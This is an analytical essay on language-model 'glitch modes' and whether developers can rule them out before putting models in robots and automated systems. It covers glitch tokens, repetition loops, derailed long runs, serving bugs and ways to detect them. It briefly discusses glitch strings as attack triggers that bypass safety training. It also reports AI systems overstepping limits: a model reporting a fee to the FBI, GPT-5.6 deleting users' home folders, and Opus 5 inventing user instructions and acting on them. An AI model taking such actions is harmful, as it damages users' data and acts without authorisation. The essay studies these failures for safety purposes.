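# Whether AI developers should rule out glitch modes before putting language models in robots and automated systems

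## The claim that glitches should be ruled out first

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots run on such models, and so do programs that write software, place orders or steer robots. Some inputs make the model stop following instructions and produce nonsense, endless repetition or pages about an unrelated subject.

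*An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* (MiguelDev, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a failure of this kind in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and called it a glitch mode. MiguelDev ended the post by asking developers to rule out glitch modes before building language models into automation and robotics, because a glitching robot could endanger people in public.

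How reasonable that request is depends a good deal on where glitches come from. The best-understood source is the conversion of text into numbers, which happens before the neural network processes anything.

### How text becomes tokens

A program called the tokenizer does the conversion. It cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments or groups of bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes it as the most popular method in the company's software library and lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the models that use it.

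The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives an example with a toy text in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The pair "u" and "g" occurs most often, 20 times (10 + 5 + 5), so "ug" becomes the first new token. The most frequent pair is then "u" and "n", at 16, which gives "un". Next, "h" and "ug", at 15, merge into "hug", so a word that started as three tokens is now one. A new word such as "bug" is split into "b" and "ug".

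Merging depends only on counts. A string that occurs often enough gets its own token, whether it is an English word, a username or a fragment of a log file. The procedure never deletes tokens, so "ug" stays in the vocabulary after "hug" is added, even if it is rarely used after that. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so it can represent any character. Its final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

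Each token's number then selects one row of a large table (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). The row is a list of trainable parameters called the token's learned vector, or embedding. The rest of the network receives only this row, not the token's letters, so what the model can do with "hug" depends on how training has shaped the row and the layers that process it.

### Why a rare token can derail a model

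*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's, it gets a token that the model is never trained on.

In a model with separate tables for input and output tokens, a token's input row gets a training signal only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the row stays near its small starting value, or drifts towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The layers above have adapted to the rows of well-used tokens, so when someone types the unused one, they receive a vector unlike any they processed in training, and training has not constrained what they do with it.

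GPT-2 differs slightly because it uses a single table for both reading and writing. To choose the next token, the network multiplies its final internal vector $h$ by every row $e_i$ to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Under the standard training objective, the gradient for row $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. If a token is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so each output step moves its row by $-\eta p_i h$ (where $\eta$ is the learning rate), a small push away from $h$. The rows of unused tokens all get much the same pushes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo use this shared direction to find unused tokens.

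Direct counts support the explanation. In *Glitch Token Catalog*, Lao Mein (2024) ranked GPT-2's tokens by the number of files they appeared in, using 20,610 files from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. Lao Mein then tried many of the rarest tokens, and most behaved as glitch tokens. Some did not, so rarity looks like the main cause but perhaps not the only one.

### The discovery in 2023

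*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins with the first systematic account of glitch tokens, in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They found the tokens by accident while sorting the models' token vectors into clusters. When they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, they kept getting the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). They asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it returned "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and spelled-out gibberish. Rumbelow and Watkins ran the same kind of test on all 50,257 tokens and considered 133 of them truly weird. They also found 241 milder cases, mostly fragments of ordinary words.

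Readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that the user davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts there. A name that appeared so often would get a token. The comments are nearly worthless as training text, and OpenAI probably filtered them out before training the models.

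Whether a string causes trouble depends on the combination of vocabulary and model. Land and Bartolo could not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-2, but they confirmed it in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models from other developers who reused GPT-2's tokenizer and trained on different text.

Nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although the older models still malfunctioned.

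### MiguelDev's experiments and argument

MiguelDev's post got little notice. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index, which dates it to 18 April 2024, lists it with 5 points from readers' votes, compared with 679 for the SolidGoldMagikarp post.

MiguelDev typed only the token " Leilan" into the smallest version of GPT-2. The model produced a long string of names of dragons, gods and angels, many beginning with "Blazing" or "Burning". In the full sample, these give way to a roughly alphabetical list of video-game titles. Three more tokens, " Dragonbound", " TAMADRA" and "aterasu", had the same effect, as did three prompts that repeated or combined the tokens, such as " Leilan Dragonbound" written three times. In the title, "boring" refers to the output, in which MiguelDev found nothing to interpret, and "effective" refers to how dependably it appeared.

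MiguelDev then turned to RLLMv3, a version of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) modified with MiguelDev's own training method, Reinforcement Learning with Layered Morphology. According to *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses*, the model trains on ten datasets one after another, and every step updates all of its weights. The first two datasets tell stories about an AI that turns evil and reforms, later ones work through ethical dilemmas, and the last three contain questions and answers in which an "Aligned AI" refuses harmful or ambiguous requests. By MiguelDev's count, the trained model resisted 1,017 of 1,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to talk a model out of its safety training. It resisted only about a third of the attempts that used a harder variant of one attack.

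MiguelDev ran two prompts, " Leilan" alone and a list of all four tokens, 200 times each on this model and concluded that they will always trigger the glitch mode. If "always" means 200 out of 200, and the runs were independent, the true rate for each prompt is at least 98.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. MiguelDev therefore asked developers to rule out glitch modes before putting language models in robots and automated systems, warning that "an embodied glitch may prove to be dangerous out in public". MiguelDev added that glitch modes "can be totally avoided" if AI companies choose their tokens carefully or find ways to create better ones.

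So the argument has three premises:

1. Glitch modes are reliably triggered, and they survive safety training.
2. Careful choice of tokens can avoid them entirely.
3. A glitch in a machine with a body could be dangerous in public.

Reliability seems well supported for the two prompts and the one model. The claim that the glitches survive safety training is weaker, because the training was one person's method applied to an old model. One reader of *Unlocking Ethical AI* called it "way overhyped", and the author agreed that the write-up was full of hype. The post includes no comparable runs on a model trained with the safety methods that large companies use.

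The GPT-2 output may also not have been a glitch. GPT-2 only continues text, and a single-token prompt gives it no task to abandon. Leilan is a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game full of dragons and gods. A list of dragons and gods roughly resembles a web page containing " Leilan", so it may be a fair continuation of the prompt. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the post. Martin Fell, who has searched for glitch tokens in several GPT models, found that GPT-2 handled " petertodd" (another famous glitch token) quite well as the name of a cryptocurrency figure, and believed the same was true of " Leilan".

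MiguelDev replied that the " Leilan" output persisted in RLLMv3 while " petertodd" lost its connection with Bitcoin, and suspected an architectural flaw. Another possible explanation is that the ten datasets contained nothing that would disturb " Leilan", but that doesn't explain the change in " petertodd". The doubt applies less to RLLMv3, since its last three datasets taught it to respond as an assistant, and an assistant given a stray word should ask what the user wants. A better test would put the token inside a request and check whether the model still carries it out.

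MiguelDev discussed avoiding glitches through the choice of tokens, commenting on the tokens of Anthropic's Claude 3 and suspecting that OpenAI had changed its vocabulary partly to get rid of glitches. If so, the change did not fully work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and Fell reports that it introduced new glitch tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted".

Land and Bartolo supply better evidence. They took the 2 percent of each model's tokens that looked most suspicious and tested whether prompts could get the model to repeat them. GPT-2 XL failed to repeat 67 of 999 candidates. GPT-J, which has the same tokenizer but different training text, failed on 200 of 999. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, failed on 10 of 993. OLMo, which reuses that tokenizer but was trained on other data, failed on 178 of 993. These models differ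 in other ways too, but using the same dataset for tokenizer and model appears to prevent most of these failures.

Tokenizer design also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two versions of a small Llama model whose vocabularies are about the same size and share the first 90 percent of their entries. One version fills the remainder with ordinary word fragments and the other with multi-word expressions. The multi-word version has far fewer tokens with vectors close to those of deliberately unused tokens. This comparison does not measure behaviour, but it agrees with MiguelDev's hunch that better tokens are possible.

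None of this rules out glitches "totally". There were still ten failures, and models also fall into repetition and nonsense when no odd token is present, which no choice of vocabulary can prevent. Repair after training is still a research topic. *GlitchPatch* (October 2026) addresses how to fix glitch tokens without changing the model's weights.

Everything in the post is also limited by its use of GPT-2, which is seven years old, had no training in following instructions in its original version, and was not connected to any other system in these experiments. The four tokens probably do nothing remarkable in a current model with a different vocabulary (Fell could recall only one old glitch token, "davidjl", that was also a glitch token in GPT-4). The experiments also don't show that newer models are safe, because those have vocabularies and gaps of their own. They establish that a short input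 can set off a failure on demand in one family of models. Finding out how often that happens in a system someone might put into a robot would require testing that system.

### Three ways to connect a model to a machine

A language model can't move anything by itself, so the physical effects of a glitch depend on what is between the model's output and the motors. There are three common arrangements.

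The model can act as a planner that calls tools. A person asks for the cup from the kitchen, and the model writes a sequence of commands that programmers have made available: go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, come back. Ordinary software carries out each command. Automation without a robot works the same way, with commands that place an order or open a valve. Gibberish is fairly harmless here if the software rejects invalid commands. The worrying failures are valid commands in the wrong place, such as "open valve" forty times in a row, and missing output when the process is waiting for "close valve".

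In a second arrangement, the language model supervises a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns high-level commands such as "walk forward" into joint movements many times a second. The language model picks the command and may revise it only every few seconds. If the language model glitched, the robot would keep its balance, because the policy controls balance. It might also keep walking, if the last valid command applies until a new one arrives.

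A vision-language-action model, or VLA, removes the layer in between. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motions directly. Some VLAs encode motions as tokens, so the network produces an arm movement the same way a chatbot produces a sentence. A wrong series of joint positions is much harder to recognise as a fault than a list of dragon names, because nearly every value within the arm's range is a movement the arm can make.

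### Why insist on elimination, and why not

MiguelDev's case rests mostly on the word "dangerous", and two further considerations strengthen it. The first is that physical harm cannot be undone. Developers of text products can wait until after release to find faults because a user who gets nonsense from a chatbot can close the window and try again, but a robot arm's first fault could injure someone standing next to it.

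A fleet of robots also usually shares one model. Engineers often make systems safer through duplication. If two machines each fail one time in a thousand, independently, both fail together one time in a million. But two copies of the same network reading the same sign do not fail independently. If the sign contains a trigger, the chance that both fail is close to the chance that one does, and adding a third copy barely helps. For the same reason, an attacker needs to find only one string. Land and Bartolo already worry about glitch tokens that arrive, by accident or on purpose, in the outside data that AI agents retrieve and process.

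There are three main objections. Nobody can prove that a model has no glitch modes, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Checking each token in GPT-2's vocabulary takes little time, but there are about 127 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. Testing is also expensive, and developers must repeat much of it for every new version of the model. Finally, it may be unnecessary, because a speed limit or an emergency stop that works independently of the model protects people whatever the model produces.

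## Deciding which failures count as glitches

The strength of these objections depends on what a developer has to rule out. A developer can check a finite list of odd tokens, but no such list exists for every kind of nonsensical output. MiguelDev's post leaves unclear which standard developers should meet, because its experiments involve four tokens while its warning covers any robot that glitches near people.

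The warning calls for defining a glitch broadly, as any state in which some input or fault makes a model abandon its task and produce repetitive, unrelated or nonsensical output. This definition describes what an observer sees, but the possible remedies depend on the cause. The documented cases have at least five causes: single odd tokens, ordinary text that ends oddly, repetition loops, long runs that go off course, and faults in the software that runs the model.

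Odd tokens are easier to identify than other causes of glitches because the developer fixes the vocabulary before release and can test every entry in it. No new glitch token can appear until somebody changes the vocabulary or the model.

### Ordinary text that ends oddly

In late July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released, could fail when a message introduced some text but didn't include it. The best-known example was "see the below" followed by a long dash. The sensible reply is to say that the text is missing. Opus 5 often made up the text instead, writing a story, a proof, or a message from an imaginary user, which it sometimes also answered.

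Nicholls's *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) draws on several hundred of these outputs. The first attempt produced the sensible reply, and the second, with the same prompt, a short and accurate biography of Nicholls's late father. Many later outputs rearranged names and projects from the account's saved memory, so they looked like plausible text about real people rather than gibberish.

The model probably treats a message that breaks off in the right way as an unfinished document, so it continues the text, as GPT-2 would, instead of answering. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, gives good evidence for this. The blogger sent the start of a file header that ended in the word "post" and got replies beginning with "_id", which turns the user's last word into "post_id". A leak of hidden text from Anthropic's servers could not have matched the user's characters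 like that. Ordinary prose did not have this effect. When the blogger cut a sentence off at "The quick brown fo", the model pointed out in all 12 tries that the message looked incomplete.

Attempts to reproduce the "see the below" failure gave very different results. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, one user got it in about 70 percent of tries. Another tried more than 30 times on Anthropic's website without getting it, then succeeded through the API, which programs use to send requests to a model. If both had faced the same 70 percent chance, the probability of 30 tries without the failure would have been $0.3^{30}$, or about 2 in 10 quadrillion, so they were almost certainly not testing the same set-up. One participant compared accounts and suspected that Anthropic's servers handled some of them differently. Others thought that Anthropic had patched the website.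 Nicholls could no longer trigger the failure reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although the previous model, Opus 4.8, was still susceptible. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote, so the patch is a guess.

The blogger's measurements explain part of the disagreement. They cover 649 requests through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's API, most of them variations on a message of three hyphens, which the formatting language Markdown displays as a line across the page. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), Opus 5 answered the hyphens with a whole document in 7 to 10 of 12 tries. Its responses to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." it still wrote a document in 9 of 12 tries. Telling the model that it was chatting with a user through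 a messaging interface reduced the count to 0 of 24.

That is a large effect, though 0 of 24 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent. Oddly, Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own failure. The blogger published the raw responses, and a review by an OpenAI model led to the withdrawal of two findings.

Anthropic can reduce this failure with further training, and an integrator, the company that builds the model into a product, can suppress most of it with a better system prompt. A check before release could have caught it, since the blogger needed only 72 requests to sort a set of short inputs into triggers and harmless ones, but somebody would have had to think of sending three hyphens. An integrator who shortens the system prompt after release may also bring the failure back, even if the model hasn't changed.

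Integrators of automated systems should worry about this more than chatbot companies should, because a program that passes logs and sensor reports to a model may have no reason to mention a user or a conversation. When the blogger sent only the heading "Maintenance Log 447:", the API returned a refusal and no text in 4 of 12 tries. In another run, Opus 5 wrote a user's question about making mooncakes, treated it as a real message and answered it. Leaks of this general kind appeared in about 1 percent of the blogger's outputs. A robot's planner that did the same would invent an instruction and then issue valid commands to carry it out.

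### Repetition loops

A looping model repeats a word, sentence or blank line until something stops it. Claude Opus 4.6 once repeated the word "are" for about 1,000 tokens in its reasoning, the working text that some models write before an answer. This happened in the code editor Cursor. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), Cursor staff called it a known problem that they had also seen in DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's Codex.

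Loops can also halt an automated process. *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response* describes a developer's request for data in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The model returned some of the data and then about 138,000 blank characters. The next program could not read the result, and that stage of the process crashed. In *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n*, a user of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models describes waiting five to ten minutes while the model produced tabs and blank lines.

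Loops reinforce themselves. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the text so far looks like text that repeats, and the model gives another repetition a higher probability. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop stayed at 10 percent after every repetition. The chance of still being in it after 100 repetitions would be $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000. Now suppose the chance of leaving starts at 50 percent and halves each time. The chance of never leaving is then

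$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

These numbers only illustrate how a model that could easily have left a loop at the start can get stuck in it for good. Whether it gets stuck also depends on how the software chooses tokens. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model can't leave the loop by chance once repetition has become the most probable continuation.

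Some loops end. Austin's Nerdy Things describes an Opus 5 run that had a correct two-sentence reply ready within 1,500 characters and then filled many lines with "Done.", "Final." and "Ship." After about 5,300 characters, the output included a remark that it was stuck in a loop, followed by the reply. This wastes a little money in a chatbot, but if a machine is waiting for the model to output "stop", the command might come too late.

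The best data on how often repetition happens covers a milder form. In *Regression* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a company reports that GPT-5.5 gave its opening message twice in a row in about 12 percent of conversations in the live product. With one particularly bad prompt, the company counted 20 exact and 6 partial repeats in 30 runs of GPT-5.5, and none in 30 runs each of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doubled messages were billed for roughly twice as many output tokens, which shows that GPT-5.5 generated the second copy.

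The company tried to stop the repeats by adding instructions. With a rule in the system prompt to give the reply exactly once, 10 of 15 runs had exact repeats, compared with 8 of 15 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Putting a similar instruction in the message that started the conversation reduced exact repeats to 1 in 15, but 5 more runs had partial ones. With both instructions, there were no exact repeats and 3 partial ones. So an integrator can make this failure rarer but can't remove it.

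It is often hard to tell whether the model or the software around it is responsible for a failure. Checking whether the same model loops at different hosts can help. The user report *Model endless repeating the same statement* describes OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download and run, getting stuck at Chutes, Cerebras and Groq. This suggests that the model is responsible. In *GPT-OSS is currently broken*, Groq users describe repeated text at the end of the same model's tool calls. The problem came and went within a day, and a model's weights don't change by the hour, so Groq's software is a more likely cause.

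If the model is at fault, the developer has to retrain it. Testing before release would catch a failure as common as GPT-5.5's if the testers used similar prompts, but they would probably miss a loop that occurs once in 100,000 requests. New prompts or different settings for choosing tokens can also trigger loops in a model that has not changed.

### Long runs that go off course

Some failures appear without a special prompt when a model runs for long enough. Vending-Bench, a 2025 study by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The model had to order stock, set prices and cover a small daily fee. Each step is easy, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that failed. A model would misread a delivery date or lose track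 of an order, then turn to a side issue and seldom recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the model filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. A better explanation seems to be that one misreading stays in the record and affects everything after it, similar to the way loops reinforce themselves. The models in the study are old now, and newer ones manage much longer tasks, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Butter-Bench, a later study by the same company, tested language models in a real robot.

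Cursor's staff also blame conversation length for some loops. In *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, they tell a user that a conversation of 33 messages can get a model stuck, and that telling it to stop repeating itself may make the problem worse. They recommend starting a new chat. Length can't be the only cause, though, since GPT-5.5 mostly doubled its first message.

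The developer can train a model to stay on course for longer, and the integrator decides how long it runs before restarting with a clear history. Testing before release is possible but slow, because a fault that takes a month of simulated trading to develop will not show up in a short test. Every deployment also builds up a history that no tester has seen, so this failure can appear at any time, even if the model has not changed.

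### Faults in the software that runs the model

Serving software sits between a trained model and its user. It runs the network's calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) and picks tokens from the resulting probabilities. A bug in this software can cause nonsensical output even when the model itself works correctly.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users answers containing phrases like "any medical today to the field of data" (screenshot in 404 Media, 2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to an optimisation the company had introduced that day. On certain GPU configurations, the low-level programs that run the model produced incorrect results, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens, which turned its answers into unrelated words. OpenAI released a fix after finding the cause.

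Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three overlapping bugs from the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and a third could drop the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated errors. This shows the risk of relying on average test scores, which can stay much the same while a small share of outputs goes badly wrong.

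These faults typically affect a small share of sessions. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, from OpenAI, describes a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that blocks any token that would break a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Even at that rate, a fleet of robots running 10,000 sessions a day could have up to 25 glitches daily.

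A fault in constrained sampling is particularly awkward because integrators use the technique to make output safe for other programs. In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)* (2026), a developer reports that GPT-5.6 Luna returned valid JSON containing rubbish, such as the Japanese word for "please" after a question in Spanish. The rubbish was severe in about 7 percent of some 55 runs, and about half of all runs had a stray space or punctuation mark in the same place. The developer suspected that the format rules blocked a token combining a question mark with a closing quotation mark, which forced the model to choose improbable alternatives. Identical requests through OpenAI's older interface did not produce the fault, which supports that theory, but the support is weaker because another user later saw the same fault there. Whatever the cause, software that rejects badly formed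 commands would have accepted this output.

Even a change to spacing can matter. In February 2026, a Microsoft moderator told erol (2026), an Azure cloud customer, that a fault in the service had removed line breaks and indentation from GPT-4.1's output. Nobody had changed the customer's prompts, but the Python code arrived as one line, which was useless because Python uses that spacing to determine what a program does.

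Only the operator of the serving software can repair such faults. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company, or the maker of a robot that runs an open-weight model on its onboard computer. Tests before release can catch existing bugs, but the operator keeps changing the software afterwards, and one such change introduced OpenAI's bug of February 2024. Certifying the model alone would therefore not cover bugs in the serving software.

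### Mistakes, hallucinations and misuse

The definition leaves out failures in which the model keeps working on its task. These include hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact, usually while trying to answer the question, and ordinary mistakes, which are bad steps towards the right goal. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that holds the folder's location, and had then deleted the user's real home folder. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", and the model was indeed still working on its task, but the deletion did more damage than pages of irrelevant text about dragons would have. A requirement limited to glitches would not cover such failures, which is a serious weakness if the aim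 is to protect people.

Several cases in this section are borderline. GPT-5.5 completed its task twice, which is harmless in a chat but would cause a second delivery in an ordering system. GPT-5.6 Luna did what the developer asked but added nonsense. Defining a glitch as a model abandoning its task would exclude both cases, so a practical rule should also count unrequested material added to a good answer.

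But that wider wording might include habits of style. ChatGPT, for example, kept mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported by PC Gamer (2026), training had rewarded a stylistic tic in one of its optional personalities, and later training could spread it elsewhere. The company retired that personality in March, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone noticed the problem, and OpenAI had to add an instruction never to talk about goblins and several other creatures. The goblins resemble a glitch because they are unrelated to the request and hard to get rid of, but the user still gets an answer. It seems reasonable to exclude such habits unless they change what a machine does.

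Misuse differs from a glitch because someone gets the output they wanted. The same input can cause either. A commenter in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* warned that the trick could get the model to act against its guardrails. Austin's Nerdy Things concluded that it was not a jailbreak, since the outputs contained arguments against removing a model's constraints even when nobody had raised the subject. Nicholls disagreed that the safety training was intact because, although the model never complied with a harmful request when writing as Claude, it did produce distressing scenes, including a suicide. Intent hardly matters when deciding what to test, because the machine fails in the same way whether or not someone intended the failure.

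### A narrow requirement or a broad one

A narrow requirement would cover only glitch tokens. Its main advantage is that a developer can meet it, since one company is responsible and the release date sets a deadline. But as far as anyone knows, it would have prevented none of the failures described above. Hyphens, ordinary words and software updates triggered some of them, and nobody could say what triggered the rest.

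A broad requirement would cover all five causes. The argument for it is that the cause makes no difference to a person standing next to the robot. However, nobody can meet such a requirement once and for all. Testers can reduce and estimate the rates of loops and derailed runs, but they can never show that those rates are zero, and any update can introduce serving faults. The requirement would therefore have to bind cloud companies and integrators as well as developers for as long as the machine is in use.

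MiguelDev's claim that developers can avoid glitches entirely is plausible only for the narrow requirement, but the danger to the public, which MiguelDev also cites, is a reason for the broad one. A developer could reasonably accept a standard that requires eliminating glitches caused by odd tokens, where testing can come close to that goal, and sets a measured maximum rate for glitches from the other four causes.

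## Finding and repairing glitch tokens

To eliminate glitches caused by odd tokens, a developer needs a list of the tokens responsible and a way to make the model handle those strings properly. Three kinds of search can produce the list, and each one below is slower and more thorough than the one before.

### Searching the vocabulary

Land and Bartolo exclude some tokens before testing. They convert every token to text and run that text through the tokenizer again. If a different token comes back, ordinary input can never produce the original, so they class it as unreachable. They also exclude tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, because a test prompt can't include part of a character. Retokenizing can also reveal configuration errors. In the Command R models from Cohere, where Land and Bartolo worked, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable.

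The next step is to inspect the embedding table. If a model has separate tables for input and output, the length of a token's input row is a good guide, since a row near zero probably belongs to a token that training hardly touched. If one table does both jobs, the method relies on the shared direction of unused rows. It averages the rows of $n$ tokens known to be unused and measures how far every other row $e_i$ points away from that average:

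$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unused}} e_j, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

The distance $d_i$ is 0 if a row points in the same direction as the average unused row, and 1 if the two are at right angles. Computing it requires no prompts.

A suspicious row doesn't prove that a token is under-trained, so Land and Bartolo run their repetition test on the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. The test uses repetitive prompts that make the right answer very probable for a normal token. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent in every prompt. To see what the 2 percent cut-off misses, they also tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo. 191 tokens failed, and more than nine in ten of them were within the cut-off. The cut-off probably misses more in models with many bad tokens. For Qwen1.5 32B, they confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidates,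 so there were likely others further down the ranking.

A token can also have an ordinary-looking row and still confuse the model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore search by the model's uncertainty. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and calculate the entropy of its prediction,

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$. If the model is certain, the entropy is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

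Calculating this for every token would be slow, so the program estimates it. It starts at some token $c$, looks at the 32 tokens with the nearest rows, and uses the gradient (the rate at which entropy changes as the row changes) to predict their entropy:

$$H(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c)$$

This straight-line estimate is accurate only close to $c$, so the program considers only neighbours. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts.

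When limited to 2,000 candidates per model, the search found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's older ranking. Most of the gain came from three models. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the search found 532 glitch tokens, up from 186 with the ranking. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking did slightly better, finding 1,893 to the search's 1,839.

Neither shortcut can show that a vocabulary is free of glitch tokens. A developer can show that only by testing every entry. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used three tests, in which the model must repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Spelling and counting are harder than repeating, because the network can use a token's letters only if training has stored them in the token's row and the layers above it. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad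 Token Spoils the Barrel*, developed the three tests into a procedure called GlitchQuiz, and also found that glitch tokens can weaken a model's safety training.

*GlitchPatch* flags a token if the model fails any of the three tests on it. The model must repeat the string byte for byte, give the letters in the right order and get the count exactly right. The model always picks its most probable next token, so another tester with the same model and settings should get the same list.

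Testing a model's whole vocabulary can take days on modest hardware. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) needed 3,575 minutes, about two and a half days, to test all 256,000 vocabulary entries of the small model Gemma-2b on two A100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Their faster method, which trains a classifier on the network's internal activity, took 97 minutes, but across five models it found only 64 percent of the glitch tokens on average.

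### Testing without the weights

An integrator who rents a model through an API can't inspect its embedding table or compute gradients, and Wu and colleagues leave such models to future work. The integrator can still test the model with prompts, as Li and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. Text-Davinci-003 correctly described the game studio Nitrome, but when the researchers deleted a space so that the question contained "TheNitrome", it wrote about curry. Across seven models with three vocabularies, they flagged 7,895 of 182,517 tokens, or 4.3 percent.

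The integrator also has to know which strings to test, and can only guess if the developer keeps its vocabulary secret. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, so Land and Bartolo could take tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary and try them on OpenAI's models. Every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Claude 2, they used a tokenizer that Anthropic had released and looked for long tokens inside longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because merging often leaves such fragments behind. Some of these caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, for which Anthropic had apparently changed the tokenizer.

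Ready-made tests are a poor substitute for searching a model's own vocabulary. The scanning tool garak includes one that asks a model to repeat known glitch strings, including " Leilan", " TAMADRA" and "aterasu", three of the four tokens in MiguelDev's post. A model with a different vocabulary will probably split these strings into ordinary tokens and pass, even if it has glitch tokens of its own.

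So the developer is much better placed than the integrator to find and repair glitch tokens. An integrator could reasonably ask the developer for the vocabulary and the test results before building the model into a machine.

### How the definition changes the count

*GlitchPatch*, which has the most recent counts, ran the three tests on every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. It flagged between 11.86 percent of the vocabulary (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50 percent (Mistral-7B), whereas Land and Bartolo had typically found 0.1 to 1 percent. The percentages differ because the two studies define a bad token differently, not because models have become twenty times worse since 2024.

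Part of the gap comes from the character-counting test. Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of flagged tokens fail only this test. A model that can copy and spell a word but miscounts its letters has made an ordinary mistake rather than abandoned its task, so these tokens should not count under the definition of a glitch mode.

*GlitchPatch* defends the test on the grounds that at least 80 to 88 percent of each vocabulary passes it, which suggests that the failures have to do with particular tokens. But they also depend on how capable the model is. Gemma-4-31B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B have vocabularies of the same size and, as far as the tests are concerned, the same tokenizer. The smaller model fails to repeat 23,464 tokens, only 8 percent more than the larger model's 21,740. But about 13,100 tokens fail only the character count in the smaller model, twice as many as the roughly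 6,500 in the larger. General weakness at counting seems a better explanation for these failures than gaps in the training text, which, if they were the main cause, would give no obvious reason for such a big difference.

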